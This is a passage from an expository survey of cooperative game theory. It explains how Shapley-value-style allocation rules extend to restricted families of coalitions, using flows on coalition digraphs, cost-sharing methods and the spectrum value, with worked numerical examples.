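The shares at smaller coalitions are also doubtful as a division of money. In the glove game, the coalition {1} is worth nothing, but if cooperation stops there, players 2 and 3 each owe 5/24 to player 1, even though they are not members. They owe it because of pairs that may have formed and broken up earlier.

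Lim also considers giving the joining player only a fraction α of the change in worth and dividing the rest equally among the other players. When all coalitions are feasible, the resulting payoffs at N are combinations of the Shapley value and equal division, which is the same family that null player neutrality produces.

### Coalitions that can shrink

Nine years before Lim's first paper, Faigle and Grabisch (2012) allowed players to leave coalitions in *Values for Markovian coalition processes*. They allow any process of coalition formation in which the probability of the next coalition depends only on the current one. Several players may join or leave at once, and the process need not end at N.

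A scenario is a sequence of coalitions that the process can produce. When only one player moves at a time, a player's scenario value is the sum of the changes in worth at the steps where that player joins or leaves. The player's process value is the average of these scenario values, weighted by each scenario's probability. If each absent player is equally likely to join next and nobody leaves, the process value equals the Shapley value.

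Suppose dairy 1 starts and dairy 2 joins. Dairy 1 then leaves, dairy 3 joins dairy 2, and dairy 1 returns. Dairy 1 loses 6 by leaving and gains 12 by returning, so it receives 6. Dairy 2 receives 6 and dairy 3 receives 12. The payoffs add up to 24, as they do in every scenario that runs from ∅ to N. If the process is certain to end at N, the process value is an efficient marginalist rule, and the weight on each arc is the expected number of upward crossings minus the expected number of downward crossings. Lim's walk, stopped at N, is one such process.

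Faigle and Grabisch also apply their method to exchange economies from the 1980s in which the Shapley value gives counterintuitive allocations, and they report plausible results. They published two follow-up papers in 2013. *A Note on Values for Markovian Coalition Processes* corrects inaccuracies in the original and revises its axioms. *A Concise Axiomatization of a Shapley-type Value for Stochastic Coalition Processes* gives a clearer proof from a slightly weaker axiom system.

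The approach is most convincing when the process has a basis outside the rule. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) models climate agreements. Countries sometimes leave these, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol. From any coalition, a country that would gain by joining or leaving does so with a probability proportional to its gain. The process stops at a coalition that no country wants to join or leave, but it can instead cycle forever. In the paper's detailed example, charging countries for leaving can make the stable coalition larger.

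In one scenario described by Grabisch and colleagues, country 1 starts an agreement, countries 2 and 3 join, and country 1 then leaves. Its payoff is v({1}) − [v(N) − v({2,3})], which is its individual worth minus the loss its departure causes. If that loss is positive, country 1 ends up with less than it could earn alone. Grabisch and colleagues therefore assume that far-sighted countries enter only scenarios that give each of them at least its individual worth.

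Unlike equal resistances, a process of this kind explains where the weights come from, but it does not make them fair. If dairy 2 always starts and nobody ever leaves, its process value in the line game is zero, even if it starts only because its yard is in the middle.

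## Any family of coalitions, 2010: the general theorem

Faigle and Grabisch let several players join at once, but they took the process of coalition formation as given. The earlier theorems that derived marginalist rules from axioms on restricted families assumed that every arc of the coalition digraph adds exactly one player. Aguilera, Di Marco and Escalante (2010) removed that assumption in *The Shapley value for arbitrary families of coalitions*. They allow any family of coalitions, including those that describe partners who accept only joint invitations, or a bargaining problem in which players act either alone or all together. Linearity and the null-player axiom still make every payoff a weighted sum of marginal contributions, and efficiency still makes the weights a unit flow. But players who join together also have to divide the resulting change in worth, and the axioms place few restrictions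 on how they do so.

### Null players when groups join

Let F be any family of coalitions that contains ∅ and N. An arc of its coalition digraph from S to T may now add several players, and v(T) − v(S) is the marginal contribution of each of them. A player is null, as before, if the worth stays the same on every arc where that player joins. A marginalist rule has one weight λᵢ(S,T) for each arc from S to T and each player i who joins on it.

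The general theorem is that a rule on F satisfies linearity and the null-player axiom if and only if it is marginalist. The "if" direction is immediate, because a weighted sum of differences in worth is linear in v and is zero when all the differences are zero.

Proving the other direction takes more than the cancellation argument for single joinings, which pairs each coalition T with T∪{i}. Take three players and the family {∅, {1}, {2}, N}. Players 1 and 2 could be shopkeepers who can merge only through player 3, a broker with no business of his own. The broker joins on two arcs, from {1} to N and from {2} to N, so his coefficient for N has to cancel against his coefficients for {1} and {2} together. The proof therefore has to treat such connected coalitions as a unit.

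### From coefficients to weights on arcs

Fix a player i. By linearity,

φᵢ(v) = Σ pᵢ(T) · v(T), summed over all non-empty feasible T,

where pᵢ(T) is i's payoff in the indicator game of T. Now keep only the arcs on which i joins. Two coalitions belong to the same component if a path of these arcs connects them, whatever the directions of the arcs.

If a coalition lies on none of these arcs, player i is null in its indicator game, so the coalition's coefficient is zero.

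Next, take a component C that does not contain ∅, and consider the game that is worth 1 at every coalition in C and 0 at every other coalition. Each arc on which i joins has both ends in C or neither, so i never changes the worth and is null. The null-player axiom and linearity then give

Σ pᵢ(T) = 0, summed over all T in C.

The component of ∅ is an exception, because v(∅) = 0 in every game and no game can be worth 1 throughout that component.

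The remaining step is a lemma about graphs. Suppose each vertex T of a connected directed graph has a number p(T), and these numbers sum to zero. Then one can choose weights λ on the arcs so that, at every vertex T, the total incoming weight minus the total outgoing weight equals p(T).

To prove it, ignore the directions of the arcs and choose a spanning tree, which is a set of arcs that connects all the vertices without forming a loop. Give every other arc weight 0. A tree with at least two vertices has a leaf, a vertex that lies on only one arc of the tree. Choose a leaf T and give its arc weight p(T) if it points towards T and −p(T) if it points away, so that the balance at T is correct. Then delete T and add p(T) to the number at its neighbour, which makes up for the effect of the deleted arc there. The remaining numbers still sum to zero. Repeat this on the smaller tree until only one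 vertex is left. Its number is therefore zero, so it needs no arc.

In the broker example, suppose the coefficients are −0.2 for {1}, −0.3 for {2} and 0.5 for N. The arc from {1} to N then gets weight 0.2, and the arc from {2} to N gets 0.3. In general, removing an arc splits the tree in two, and the arc's weight is the sum of the coefficients on the side it points to.

These weights turn coefficients into marginal contributions. In the sum of p(T)·v(T) over a component, replace each p(T) by incoming weight minus outgoing weight. Each λ(S,T) then appears once with v(T) and a plus sign and once with v(S) and a minus sign, so

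Σ p(T) · v(T) = Σ λ(S,T) · [v(T) − v(S)].

The component of ∅ consists of ∅ and the coalitions T that i can form directly from it. No other non-empty feasible coalition lies inside such a T, so the arc from ∅ is the only one that leads to T, and i cannot join again once T has formed. Since v(∅) = 0, each term pᵢ(T)·v(T) equals pᵢ(T)·[v(T) − v(∅)], which is a weighted marginal contribution. Summing over all the components shows that the rule is marginalist.

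Algaba and colleagues extended the theorem to lists of coalitions, one from each of several overlapping groups. They prove the graph lemma differently, and their argument has a gap. They use induction, removing at each step a vertex that has no outgoing arc and whose removal leaves the graph connected. Such a vertex may not exist. The broker's arcs are {1} → N ← {2}, so only N has no outgoing arc, and removing it separates {1} from {2}. The spanning-tree proof doesn't have this gap because a leaf may lie at either end of its arc, so the lemma and the theorem still hold.

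### Efficiency and the unit flow

Aguilera and colleagues' second general result concerns efficiency. Add the weights of all the players who join on an arc:

Λ(S,T) = Σ λᵢ(S,T), summed over the players i in T∖S.

A marginalist rule is efficient if and only if Λ is a unit flow. To see why, add up all the payoffs:

Σ φᵢ(v) = Σ Λ(S,T) · [v(T) − v(S)], summed over all arcs.

The coefficient of v(T) on the right-hand side is the flow into T minus the flow out of T. Efficiency requires this side to equal v(N) in every game. Since the worths of the non-empty coalitions can take any values independently, this happens exactly when the coefficient is 1 at N and 0 at every other non-empty coalition. These are the conditions for a unit flow. A total of 1 then leaves ∅, because all the flow that arrives at N must have started at ∅.

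If the weights are non-negative, one can picture the rule as a lottery over maximal chains and a fixed division of the gain on each arc. Every family that contains ∅ and N has a maximal chain, so it has at least one efficient marginalist rule. This includes the families for bargaining problems and fixed-size teams. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López objected that averaging over single joinings does not apply to these cases.

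### Two dairies with one tanker

Suppose dairies 2 and 3 own a single tanker between them, and neither can take part without the other. The feasible family is {∅, {1}, {2,3}, N}. It has two maximal chains, one through {1} and one through {2,3}. If both chains have probability 1/2 and players who join together split their gain equally, the payoffs are

φ₁(v) = ½ [v({1}) + v(N) − v({2,3})],

φ₂(v) = φ₃(v) = ¼ [v({2,3}) + v(N) − v({1})].

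With the worths from the line game, the calculation is:

| Arc | Flow | Change in worth | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ to {1} | 1/2 | 0 | 0 to dairy 1 |
| ∅ to {2,3} | 1/2 | 12 | 3 each to dairies 2 and 3 |
| {1} to N | 1/2 | 24 | 6 each to dairies 2 and 3 |
| {2,3} to N | 1/2 | 12 | 6 to dairy 1 |

The dairies receive (6, 9, 9). Dairy 1 gets what it would get if the other two were one player in an ordinary two-player game.

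The axioms allow many other rules on this family. Let p be the flow through {1}. By efficiency, dairy 1 has weight p on its first arc and 1 − p on its second. The weights of dairies 2 and 3 sum to 1 − p on the arc from ∅ and to p on the arc from {1}, but the axioms do not determine how either total is divided. Dairy 2 could have all the weight on both arcs, which would give (6, 18, 0) when p = 1/2. Its weights could even exceed these totals, with negative weights for dairy 3, unless monotonicity rules that out.

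### Dividing a joint gain

By symmetry, dairies 2 and 3 must receive equal payoffs, because exchanging them maps every feasible coalition to itself and so changes neither the family nor any game on it. The same is true of two partners in the family of couples that Béal and colleagues describe, in which a coalition must include both partners or neither. Each arc then adds one whole couple. Under the axioms, the couples are the players of an unrestricted game, and by symmetry the partners share their couple's payoff equally.

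Symmetry restricts the rule much less when players who arrive together are not interchangeable. On the arc from {1} to N, shopkeeper 2 and the broker arrive together, but only the shopkeeper can also act alone. Exchanging the two shopkeepers preserves the family, so both must follow the same formula. The flow leaving each shopkeeper's own coalition is 1/2, and if the arriving shopkeeper's part of it is b, the broker's part is 1/2 − b. Suppose the shops earn nothing separately and 1 after the merger. Each shopkeeper then gets b and the broker gets 1 − 2b, so the broker gets nothing if b = 1/2 and the whole gain if b = 0. The rules for both values of b satisfy linearity, efficiency, symmetry, monotonicity and the null-player axiom.

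Four families with three players show how many parameters the axioms leave free:

| Feasible coalitions besides ∅ and N | Linearity | and null-player axiom | and efficiency | and symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2,3} | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| {1} and {2} | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| {1}, {2} and {3} | 12 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} | 12 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

For the dairies with one tanker, the free parameter is the probability of a chain, and for the shopkeepers it is the broker's share. In the last two families all three players are interchangeable, so the axioms again determine a single rule, with equally probable chains and equal splits.

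A unique rule can still be a poor one, as the third family, the pure bargaining problem, shows. Suppose player 1 brings savings of 10 and the others bring nothing, so {1} and N are worth 10 and {2} and {3} are worth 0. The rule gives (20/3, 5/3, 5/3). Player 1 gives up a third of its savings to two players who contribute nothing, and would do better alone.

The null-player axiom doesn't protect player 1 here, because players 2 and 3 are not null. Player 2 joins {3} together with player 1, and the worth rises from 0 to 10. Restricting cooperation usually makes more players null, since they have fewer chances to change a coalition's worth. But when players arrive in groups, it can make fewer players null, because a player who adds nothing may always arrive with someone who adds a lot.

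Other weights would not solve the problem, even without symmetry. A player keeps all of its own savings only if its weights sum to 1, so three players would need weights that sum to 3. But the sum of all the players' weights is the total flow over all arcs, which is 2 because every maximal chain in this family has two arcs. So no rule that satisfies linearity, the null-player axiom and efficiency lets all three players keep their own savings. This is a strong reason not to apply these axioms to bargaining problems. The conflict does not arise when players join one at a time, because every chain then has n arcs and efficiency makes each player's weights sum to 1.

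For the dairies with one tanker, however, no rule can always return savings to the dairy that brought them. If dairy 2 brings savings of 10, the worths of {2,3} and N rise by 10, as they would if dairy 3 had brought them. The game is the same in both cases, so a rule must divide the money the same way.

### Different weights for the same rule

When players join one at a time, the payoffs determine every weight, because each component of a player's arcs is a single arc. When players can arrive in groups, the payoffs still determine the coefficients pᵢ(T) but may not determine the weights. A component may then contain an undirected cycle, which is a closed loop of arcs when their directions are ignored. If it does, several sets of weights have the same balance at every coalition.

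At least four players are necessary for this. Suppose three traders can each work alone, and any two of them can form a partnership only with a notary, player 4. The feasible coalitions are ∅, {1}, {2}, {3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} and N. The notary joins on six arcs, which form a ring:

{1} → {1,2,4} ← {2} → {2,3,4} ← {3} → {1,3,4} ← {1}.

Suppose we add a number ε to the notary's weight on the first arc of the ring, subtract ε from the weight on the second, and keep alternating around the ring. The two changes at each coalition on the ring cancel, so the notary's payoff stays the same in every game.

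Let all six maximal chains have probability 1/6, and let the notary and the arriving trader split each joint gain equally. Each then has weight 1/12 on every arc of the ring. With ε = 1/12, the notary's weights alternate between 1/6 and 0, while the traders' weights stay at 1/12, so the total flow on the ring alternates between 1/4 and 1/12. The notary takes two thirds of the gain on three of the arcs and nothing on the other three, yet everyone's payoffs are the same as under equal splits. Different chain probabilities and different divisions of a group's gain can therefore produce the same payoffs. This does not affect the theorem on efficiency, because its proof applies to every set of weights that represents the rule.

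If a player's arcs contain no undirected cycle, the weights are unique. Every component is then a tree, and the weight on each arc must equal the sum of the coefficients on the side it points to.

### Starting from unanimity games

Aguilera and colleagues present a second framework, which keeps linearity but replaces the null-player axiom and efficiency with a condition on unanimity games. Every game on F is a sum of unanimity games weighted by its feasible dividends, so by linearity the payoffs in unanimity games determine the payoffs in every other game. The framework doesn't use chains or arcs, so it doesn't matter how many players join at a time.

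The most familiar condition is Shapley's, under which the members of a coalition divide the worth of its unanimity game equally and everyone else gets nothing. On an arbitrary family this gives the rule that Calvo and Gutiérrez-López later studied. They also gave a reason to extend rules through dividends. If payoffs depend only on the worths of feasible coalitions, and making a coalition with zero dividend infeasible changes no payoff, then each rule for unrestricted games has only one extension to restricted families. The extension applies the original rule to the game in which each coalition's worth is the sum of the dividends of the feasible coalitions it contains. Every infeasible coalition has zero dividend in that game, so removing them one at a time doesn't change the payoffs.

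The second condition is stronger than it looks. In the line game with v({1,3}) = 0, the coalition {1,3} has dividend zero. The condition therefore requires the Shapley payoffs of (5, 11, 8) to stay the same when {1,3} becomes infeasible, even though the two outer dairies can then no longer meet without dairy 2. The uniform-chain rule changes the payoffs to (7.5, 4.5, 12), because its payoffs depend directly on which joining orders are possible.

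Dubey (2024), in *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value*, gives another justification of the Shapley value that does not rely on joining orders. He represents any game by assigning costly facilities to the players so that an equitable division of the total cost is obvious. That division is the Shapley value, and the representation also extends the value to some situations where not all coalitions can form.

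Aguilera and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions on the family for their two frameworks to coincide. Dividing each coalition's unanimity game equally among its members defines a rule, and the proof of the general theorem gives a test of whether that rule is marginalist. For each player i, the rule must give i zero in two kinds of game: the indicator game of any coalition that lies on none of i's arcs, and the game that is worth 1 throughout one component without ∅ and 0 elsewhere. The test is necessary because i is null in all these games, and sufficient because the proof used the null-player axiom only for them. The rule is efficient when N is feasible, so if it passes the test, it is one of the flow rules.

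The dairies with one tanker pass. Equal division of dividends gives

φ₁(v) = ⅔ v({1}) + ⅓ [v(N) − v({2,3})],

φ₂(v) = φ₃(v) = ⅙ v({2,3}) + ⅓ [v(N) − v({1})],

which is a marginalist rule with a flow of 2/3 through {1} and 1/3 through {2,3}. It is as if the three dairies arrived in random order and the pair could start only when both its members were present. Dairy 1 is then ready before the pair with probability 2/3. The payoffs are (4, 10, 10), compared with (6, 9, 9) under equal chains. The choice is between counting the pair as two players and counting it as one, and a similar choice separates the Owen value from its size-weighted variants.

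Families with a fixed team size usually fail the test. Suppose that only ∅, N and teams of k players can form. For each player i, one component consists of N and all the teams without i. In the game that is worth 1 on this component and 0 elsewhere, the dividend of N is 1 minus the number of those teams, and i receives 1/n of that dividend. This amount is zero only if exactly one team excludes i, which means k = n − 1. With three players, teams of two pass the test, and equal division of dividends coincides with the rule for equal chains and equal splits.

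The test fails when k = 1, which is the bargaining problem. If players 1 and 2 each earn 1 alone, player 3 earns nothing alone, and all three together earn 1, then player 3 is null, but equal division of dividends makes it pay 1/3. However, the same rule lets every player keep its own savings, which no flow rule can do in this family.

When players join one at a time, equal division of dividends satisfies the null-player axiom only if every coalition can form. Suppose some coalition is infeasible, and let U be an infeasible coalition of maximum size. Add a player i to U and call the result T. T and every coalition containing it are feasible, because they are larger than U. Since U cannot form, player i never joins to form T, so i is null in the indicator game of T. But the dividends in this game are the same as if every coalition could form, so i receives the ordinary Shapley payoff, (t−1)!(n−t)!/n!,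 where t is the number of players in T. This payoff is positive, which violates the axiom. In the road example, U is {1,3}, i is dairy 2 and the payoff is 1/3. Myerson's rule gives dairy 2 this amount, but no marginalist rule does.

### Flows in cost sharing

Flow rules had already appeared in work on cost sharing. Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, consider agents who each demand a whole number of units of their own good. A function C gives the cost of every combination of quantities and never falls when someone demands more. Agents pay non-negative shares that add up to the total cost and depend additively on C.

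The network has one vertex for each combination of quantities between zero and the actual demands, and each arc adds one unit for one agent. Moulin and Vohra prove that every additive method comes from a non-negative unit flow on this network, together with a division of the flow on each arc among all the agents. An agent's share is a weighted sum of cost increases, as in a marginalist rule. But because the theorem does not assume the null-player axiom, an agent may also pay for units that another agent ordered.

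Suppose dairy 1 orders two cooling tanks and dairy 2 orders one, at these costs:

| | No tank for dairy 1 | One tank | Two tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tank for dairy 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| One tank for dairy 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Three paths lead from no tanks to the full order of three. If each path has probability 1/3 and every dairy pays for its own tanks, dairy 1 pays (6 + 5 + 3)/3 = 14/3 and dairy 2 pays (2 + 3 + 5)/3 = 10/3. If the dairies instead split the cost of every tank equally, each pays 4 whatever the flow, because the cost increases along any path add up to 8.

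Moulin and Vohra's Dummy axiom, the cost-sharing version of the null-player axiom, distinguishes the two methods. It requires that an agent whose units never raise the cost pay nothing. With this axiom, each agent pays for exactly the units that agent ordered, and the flow is unique. If everyone demands a single unit, the resulting methods are Weber's random-order values. The axiom can determine who pays here because each arc belongs to one agent. If the family has players arriving in groups, the axiom only narrows the choice to the players who join.

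Whether to accept the axiom depends on the service. Moulin and Vohra observe that senders pay the same for rural and urban letters, even though delivery costs differ, but pay more for international mail than for domestic mail. Both ways of charging are common, and the flow representation covers both.

A spanning tree gives weights with the right balance at each vertex but does not control their signs. Moulin and Vohra need non-negative weights, and they obtain them from Hall's marriage theorem, a result about when every member of one set can be matched with a suitable member of another. Their proof treats vertices with positive coefficients as demand and those with negative coefficients as supply. The requirement that nobody pays a negative share guarantees that every set of demand vertices has enough supply below it.

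The representation also implies that, for additive methods with non-negative shares, the Dummy axiom is equivalent to the seemingly weaker condition that one agent pays the whole cost if all the others are free to serve. Every such method is an average of simple methods, each of which follows one increasing sequence of quantities and charges the cost of each step to a single agent. An average can charge everything to one agent only if every simple method in it does the same. Applying this to cost functions that depend on only one agent's quantity shows that each step must add units for the agent who pays for it, so an agent whose units are free never pays.

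## When the axioms leave more than one rule, 2013 to 2025

If players may join in groups, every family that contains ∅ and N has at least one efficient marginalist rule, and most families have many. Hellman and Peretz consider only players joining one at a time. They impose additivity, efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom on an arbitrary family, and ask when at least one rule satisfies them and when exactly one does. Some families have no such rule. Among connected communication graphs, only complete graphs and cycles have exactly one, so choosing a rule for any other connected graph requires more than Shapley's axioms.

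### When a rule exists

In this model a player is null if the worth stays the same whenever he joins a coalition alone, so joint arrivals do not count. In the example of the two dairies with one tanker, F = {∅, {1}, {2,3}, N}. Dairies 2 and 3 never join alone, so they are null in every game. Dairy 1 can join ∅ or {2,3}. If {2,3} and N are worth 1 and {1} is worth 0, dairy 1 adds nothing in either case, so it is null too. All three dairies must then receive 0, but efficiency requires their payoffs to sum to 1. No rule can satisfy both the null-player axiom and efficiency, even without additivity or symmetry. If joint arrivals count, dairies 2 and 3 are not null in this game and the conflict disappears. This is why Aguilera and colleagues' theorem does provide rules for this family, such as the one that pays (6, 9, 9) in the line game.

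Under the general condition, a rule exists if and only if there is a chain of feasible coalitions from ∅ to N in which each coalition differs from the one before by exactly one player. Coalitions may shrink as well as grow along the chain, so a player can leave and return later.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose no chain of feasible coalitions links the empty coalition to N by adding or removing one player at a time. Give worth 1 to N and to every coalition that such changes can reach from N, and worth 0 to the rest. No single player's joining or leaving changes the worth, so every player is null, and a rule that gives null players nothing cannot distribute the 1 that N is worth. If there is a chain, credit each player with the change in worth each time he joins or leaves along it. The credits add up to v(N), and null players get nothing. Averaging this rule over all relabellings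 of the players that preserve the family makes it symmetric as well.

Hellman and Peretz give a family of coalitions among five players that has only one chain. Players 1, 2 and 3 join in that order, player 1 leaves, players 4 and 5 join in turn, and player 1 returns. The feasible coalitions are the eight that occur along the way, counting ∅ and N.

Player 1's payoff is

φ₁(v) = v({1}) + [v({2,3}) − v({1,2,3})] + [v(N) − v({2,3,4,5})].

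This is part of the only rule for the family, and the rule violates monotonicity. Suppose {1,2,3}, {2,3,4,5} and N are worth 1 and all other coalitions are worth 0. No coalition loses worth by growing, yet player 1 receives −1 because the rule penalizes him for leaving {1,2,3}.

A monotonic rule exists if and only if there is a chain on which players only join. Adding the coalition {1,2,3,4} to the example creates exactly one such chain, on which players join in the order 1-2-3-4-5. The enlarged family therefore has one monotonic rule, but without requiring monotonicity, two parameters remain free. The monotonic rule does not depend on {2,3}, {2,3,4} or {2,3,4,5}, since none of them lies on that chain.

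A family is well-connected if every feasible coalition lies on an increasing chain. All regular families are well-connected, including the connected coalitions of any connected graph.

### The free parameter on the road

In the example of the dairies along a road, the null-player axiom, efficiency and symmetry reduce the 18 coefficients of a linear rule to the one free parameter found earlier.

Let t be the combined weight of the orders 1-2-3 and 3-2-1, in which dairy 2 joins second. (This is twice the probability p used earlier.) The payoffs in the line game are

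(9 − 3t, 9t, 15 − 6t).

In the game where every non-empty coalition is worth 1, only the first dairy to join adds any value, and the payoffs are (t/2, 1 − t, t/2). Monotonicity therefore requires t to be between 0 and 1. Without monotonicity, t could be 2, which gives payoffs of (3, 18, 3).

| t | Source of the weights | Payoffs in the line game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dairy 2 always starts | (9, 0, 15) |
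| 1/2 | All four orders are equally likely | (7.5, 4.5, 12) |
| 3/5 | Electrical currents | (7.2, 5.4, 11.4) |
| 2/3 | Each dairy able to join next has the same chance | (7, 6, 11) |
| 1 | A dairy at one end of the road starts | (6, 9, 9) |

Any weighted average of two rules that satisfy the axioms also satisfies them, so a family with two rules has infinitely many. The weights may be negative, provided they sum to 1. On a well-connected family, sufficiently extreme weights always produce a rule that violates monotonicity. Hellman and Peretz conclude that the rule on such a family is unique exactly when every linear rule that satisfies the axioms is monotonic.

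### Only complete graphs and cycles

In a complete graph every player has a link to every other. All coalitions are then feasible and Shapley's theorem applies.

In a cycle, the players form a ring, like dairies around a lake, and the feasible coalitions are the unbroken stretches of shore. Rotating the ring can carry any stretch to any other of the same length, and reflecting it can swap a stretch's two ends. By symmetry, all arcs from coalitions of one size to coalitions of the next therefore have the same weight. Because the weights at each step sum to 1, this determines all of them. With n dairies, each of the n arcs leaving ∅ and each of the n arcs into N has weight 1/n, and every arc in between has weight 1/(2n).

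The result still differs from the Shapley value. In the unanimity game of a stretch, a dairy in its interior can complete the stretch only by joining last. The dairies already present must include both of its neighbours, and since they form a single stretch, they must include every other dairy around the lake. An interior dairy therefore gets 1/n, and the two dairies at the ends share the rest equally. With four dairies, the payoffs in the unanimity game of {1,2,3} are (3/8, 1/4, 3/8, 0), whereas the Shapley value gives 1/3 to each of the first three.

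Every other connected graph has at least two rules. Suppose that no relabelling that preserves the graph puts player x in player y's place. One lottery uses an order that starts with x and all its relabelled versions, and a second uses an order that starts with y and all its relabelled versions. In the game where every non-empty coalition is worth 1, player y gets nothing from the first lottery and something from the second. On the road, dairies 1 and 2 are such a pair, and the two lotteries give t = 1 and t = 0.

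That leaves the graphs in which all players are alike, where the rules can differ in how the orders end. A graph has connected complements if removing any connected coalition leaves the other players connected. If a graph lacks this property, let A be a largest connected coalition whose removal disconnects the others. Then exactly two players, x and y, are outside A, and they are not linked. If more players were outside, we could add one of them to A and still leave the rest disconnected.

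Suppose one order ends with x and then y, and another ends with two linked players. The second order exists because, when all players are alike, no single departure disconnects the graph, and one can show that a neighbour of the departing player can then leave without disconnecting the rest. Each order defines a lottery that picks all its relabelled versions with equal probability. In the unanimity game of A∪{x}, player x earns 1 if he joins last, or if he joins next to last and y follows. His chance of joining last is 1/n in both lotteries. Relabelling preserves links, so the lottery with the linked pair never produces an order ending with x and then y, and x gets exactly 1/n. The other lottery sometimes produces such an order, so x gets more.

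For example, suppose there are three pairs of rival firms, and each firm can deal with everyone except its own rival. All six firms are alike. In the unanimity game on the five firms other than its rival, a firm gets 1/3 if the last two firms to join are always rivals, and 1/6 if they never are.

The remaining step is to find the graphs with connected complements. If no player has more than two links, the graph is a line or a cycle. A line of three or more players does not qualify, because removing a middle player separates the two sides.

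Otherwise, let d be the largest number of links that any player has, with d at least 3. Start from a player with d links and extend these links to a tree that connects everyone. The tree has at least d leaves (players with only one link in the tree). If everyone except two leaves forms a coalition, the tree keeps that coalition connected, so the two leaves must be linked to each other in the graph. Every leaf is therefore linked to all other leaves and to its neighbour in the tree. Nobody has more than d links, so there are exactly d leaves, and the tree consists of d branches from one central player.

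If every branch is a single link, everyone is linked to everyone, so the graph is complete. Otherwise, some branch is longer and ends with x′ and then x. Let y and z be two other leaves. Cutting the link between x′ and x in the tree and attaching x to y gives a new tree in which x′ and z are leaves, so they must have a link in the graph. But z already had d links, none of them to x′, which contradicts the choice of d. The graph must therefore be complete or a cycle.

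### Additive rules that are not linear

Shapley assumed additivity, but the parameter counts for the road assume linearity. Under an additive rule, multiplying a game by a fraction multiplies the payoffs by the same fraction, but multiplying the game by √2 need not multiply the payoffs by √2. Hellman and Peretz prove that this difference never affects whether a rule exists or is unique. However, if more than one linear rule exists, some additive rules are not linear.

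An additive rule that is not linear can be built from two different linear rules. The construction splits every real number x into two parts, x = a(x) + b(x), so that the parts of a sum are the sums of the parts, rational numbers have b-part 0, and rational multiples of √2 have a-part 0. The existence of such a split depends on the axiom of choice, and nobody can write one down explicitly. The construction then applies one linear rule to the a-parts of the worths and the other to the b-parts, and adds the payoffs. The combined rule inherits additivity, efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom.

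With t = 1 for the a-parts and t = 0 for the b-parts, the dairies receive (6, 9, 9) in the line game. Multiplying every profit by √2 changes the allocation to √2 · (9, 0, 15), so a change of currency alone can leave dairy 2 with nothing.

If only one linear rule exists, the two ingredients are the same and the construction produces nothing new. This is why additivity was enough for Shapley. Monotonicity also rules out additive rules that are not linear, because it makes an additive rule continuous and therefore linear. For accounts kept in whole cents, any additive rule gives the same payoffs as some linear rule, so the distinction matters more for theorems than in practice.

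### The centre of a star

In simple majority voting on a star with at least three outer players, every rule that satisfies the axioms gives the centre 0 and divides the total equally among the outer players. The centre gets 0 because it always joins before the decisive vote. A star with two outer players is the same as the road. Two votes out of three are enough there, so the centre can be decisive by joining second, and it gets t.

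Write 0 for the centre and let t again be the probability that it joins second. In any game on a star, its payoff is

(1 − t) · v({0}) + t · (average of v({0,i}) − v({i}) over the outer players i).

In a star of any size, the worths of coalitions with three or more members do not affect the centre's payoff. The centre can leave only coalitions with at most one other member, because the remaining players must stay connected. This is an extreme case of the mismatch between joining and leaving that Hellman and Peretz point out.

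An extra axiom can select a value of t, but it cannot raise the centre's payoff in the majority game, where all the rules agree. With three outer players, Myerson's rule gives the centre 1/2 because it counts a change in worth that the coalition digraph leaves out.

### The spectrum value

In *Spectrum value for coalitional games*, Álvarez-Mozos, Hellman and Winter (2013) had already found an extra axiom that selects one rule for players in a row. Their players are political parties ordered from left to right, and a coalition grows by adding the next party at either end. A coalition of all n parties can form in 2ⁿ⁻¹ such orders. The spectrum value gives these orders equal probability, so it is the uniform-chain rule for a line, with t = 1/2 on the road.

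The additional axiom concerns veto players, without whom every coalition is worth 0. Unlike hierarchical strength and the chain axiom, it does not involve counting chains. Let i and j be veto players, with i to the left of j. The change in i's payoff when j swaps places with the next party to its right must equal the change in j's payoff when i instead swaps places with the next party to its left. If one of them is already at the edge and cannot move, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues set the other's payoff after the move to 0.

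In the unanimity game of {1,2} on the spectrum 1-2-3, players 1 and 2 are veto players. If player 2 moves outward, the spectrum becomes 1-3-2. Player 3 is null there, and symmetry gives the other two players 1/2 each. Player 1 is at the left edge and cannot move, so the axiom gives

φ₁ − 1/2 = φ₂ − 0.

Since the payoffs sum to 1, player 1 gets 3/4 and player 2 gets 1/4, the same payoffs as when all four orders are equally likely. The proof for longer spectra works the same way, starting with coalitions that span the whole spectrum and moving to shorter ones.

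The result depends heavily on the convention about the edge. The convention is defensible, since no coalition is worth anything if a veto player steps off the spectrum. But if an edge player who tried to move stayed in place instead, player 2's payoff would not change, and the right-hand side of the equation would be 0. Players 1 and 2 would then get 1/2 each, which corresponds to t = 1. The same paper gives that rule, the average of the left-to-right and right-to-left orders, as an example that satisfies all the axioms except the one about veto players. For the dairies, the allocation is either (7.5, 4.5, 12) or (6, 9, 9), depending on the convention.

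In simple majority voting, the spectrum value gives more power to parties about halfway between the centre and an extreme. Six parties of equal size receive (1/8, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/8). As the required majority grows, power shifts toward the extremes, and under unanimity the two most extreme parties get 1/2 each.

Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues apply the spectrum value to the Israeli parliament, where a majority is 61 of 120 seats. In 1981 Hadash, on the far left, and Agudah, a religious party that they place in the centre, had four seats each. The Shapley value gives both about 7 per cent of the power, but the spectrum value gives Hadash nothing and Agudah 7.8 per cent. In 1984 Hadash again had four seats, but its spectrum value was 7.4 per cent. They attribute this to gains by the Labour party, although their tables list 47 seats for Labour in both years. Another possible reason is that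 Hadash could complete a majority without Likud, the largest party on the right, in 1984 but not in 1981. All the parties to the left of Likud together had 65 seats in 1984, up from 60 in 1981, which was one too few.

### Shared facilities

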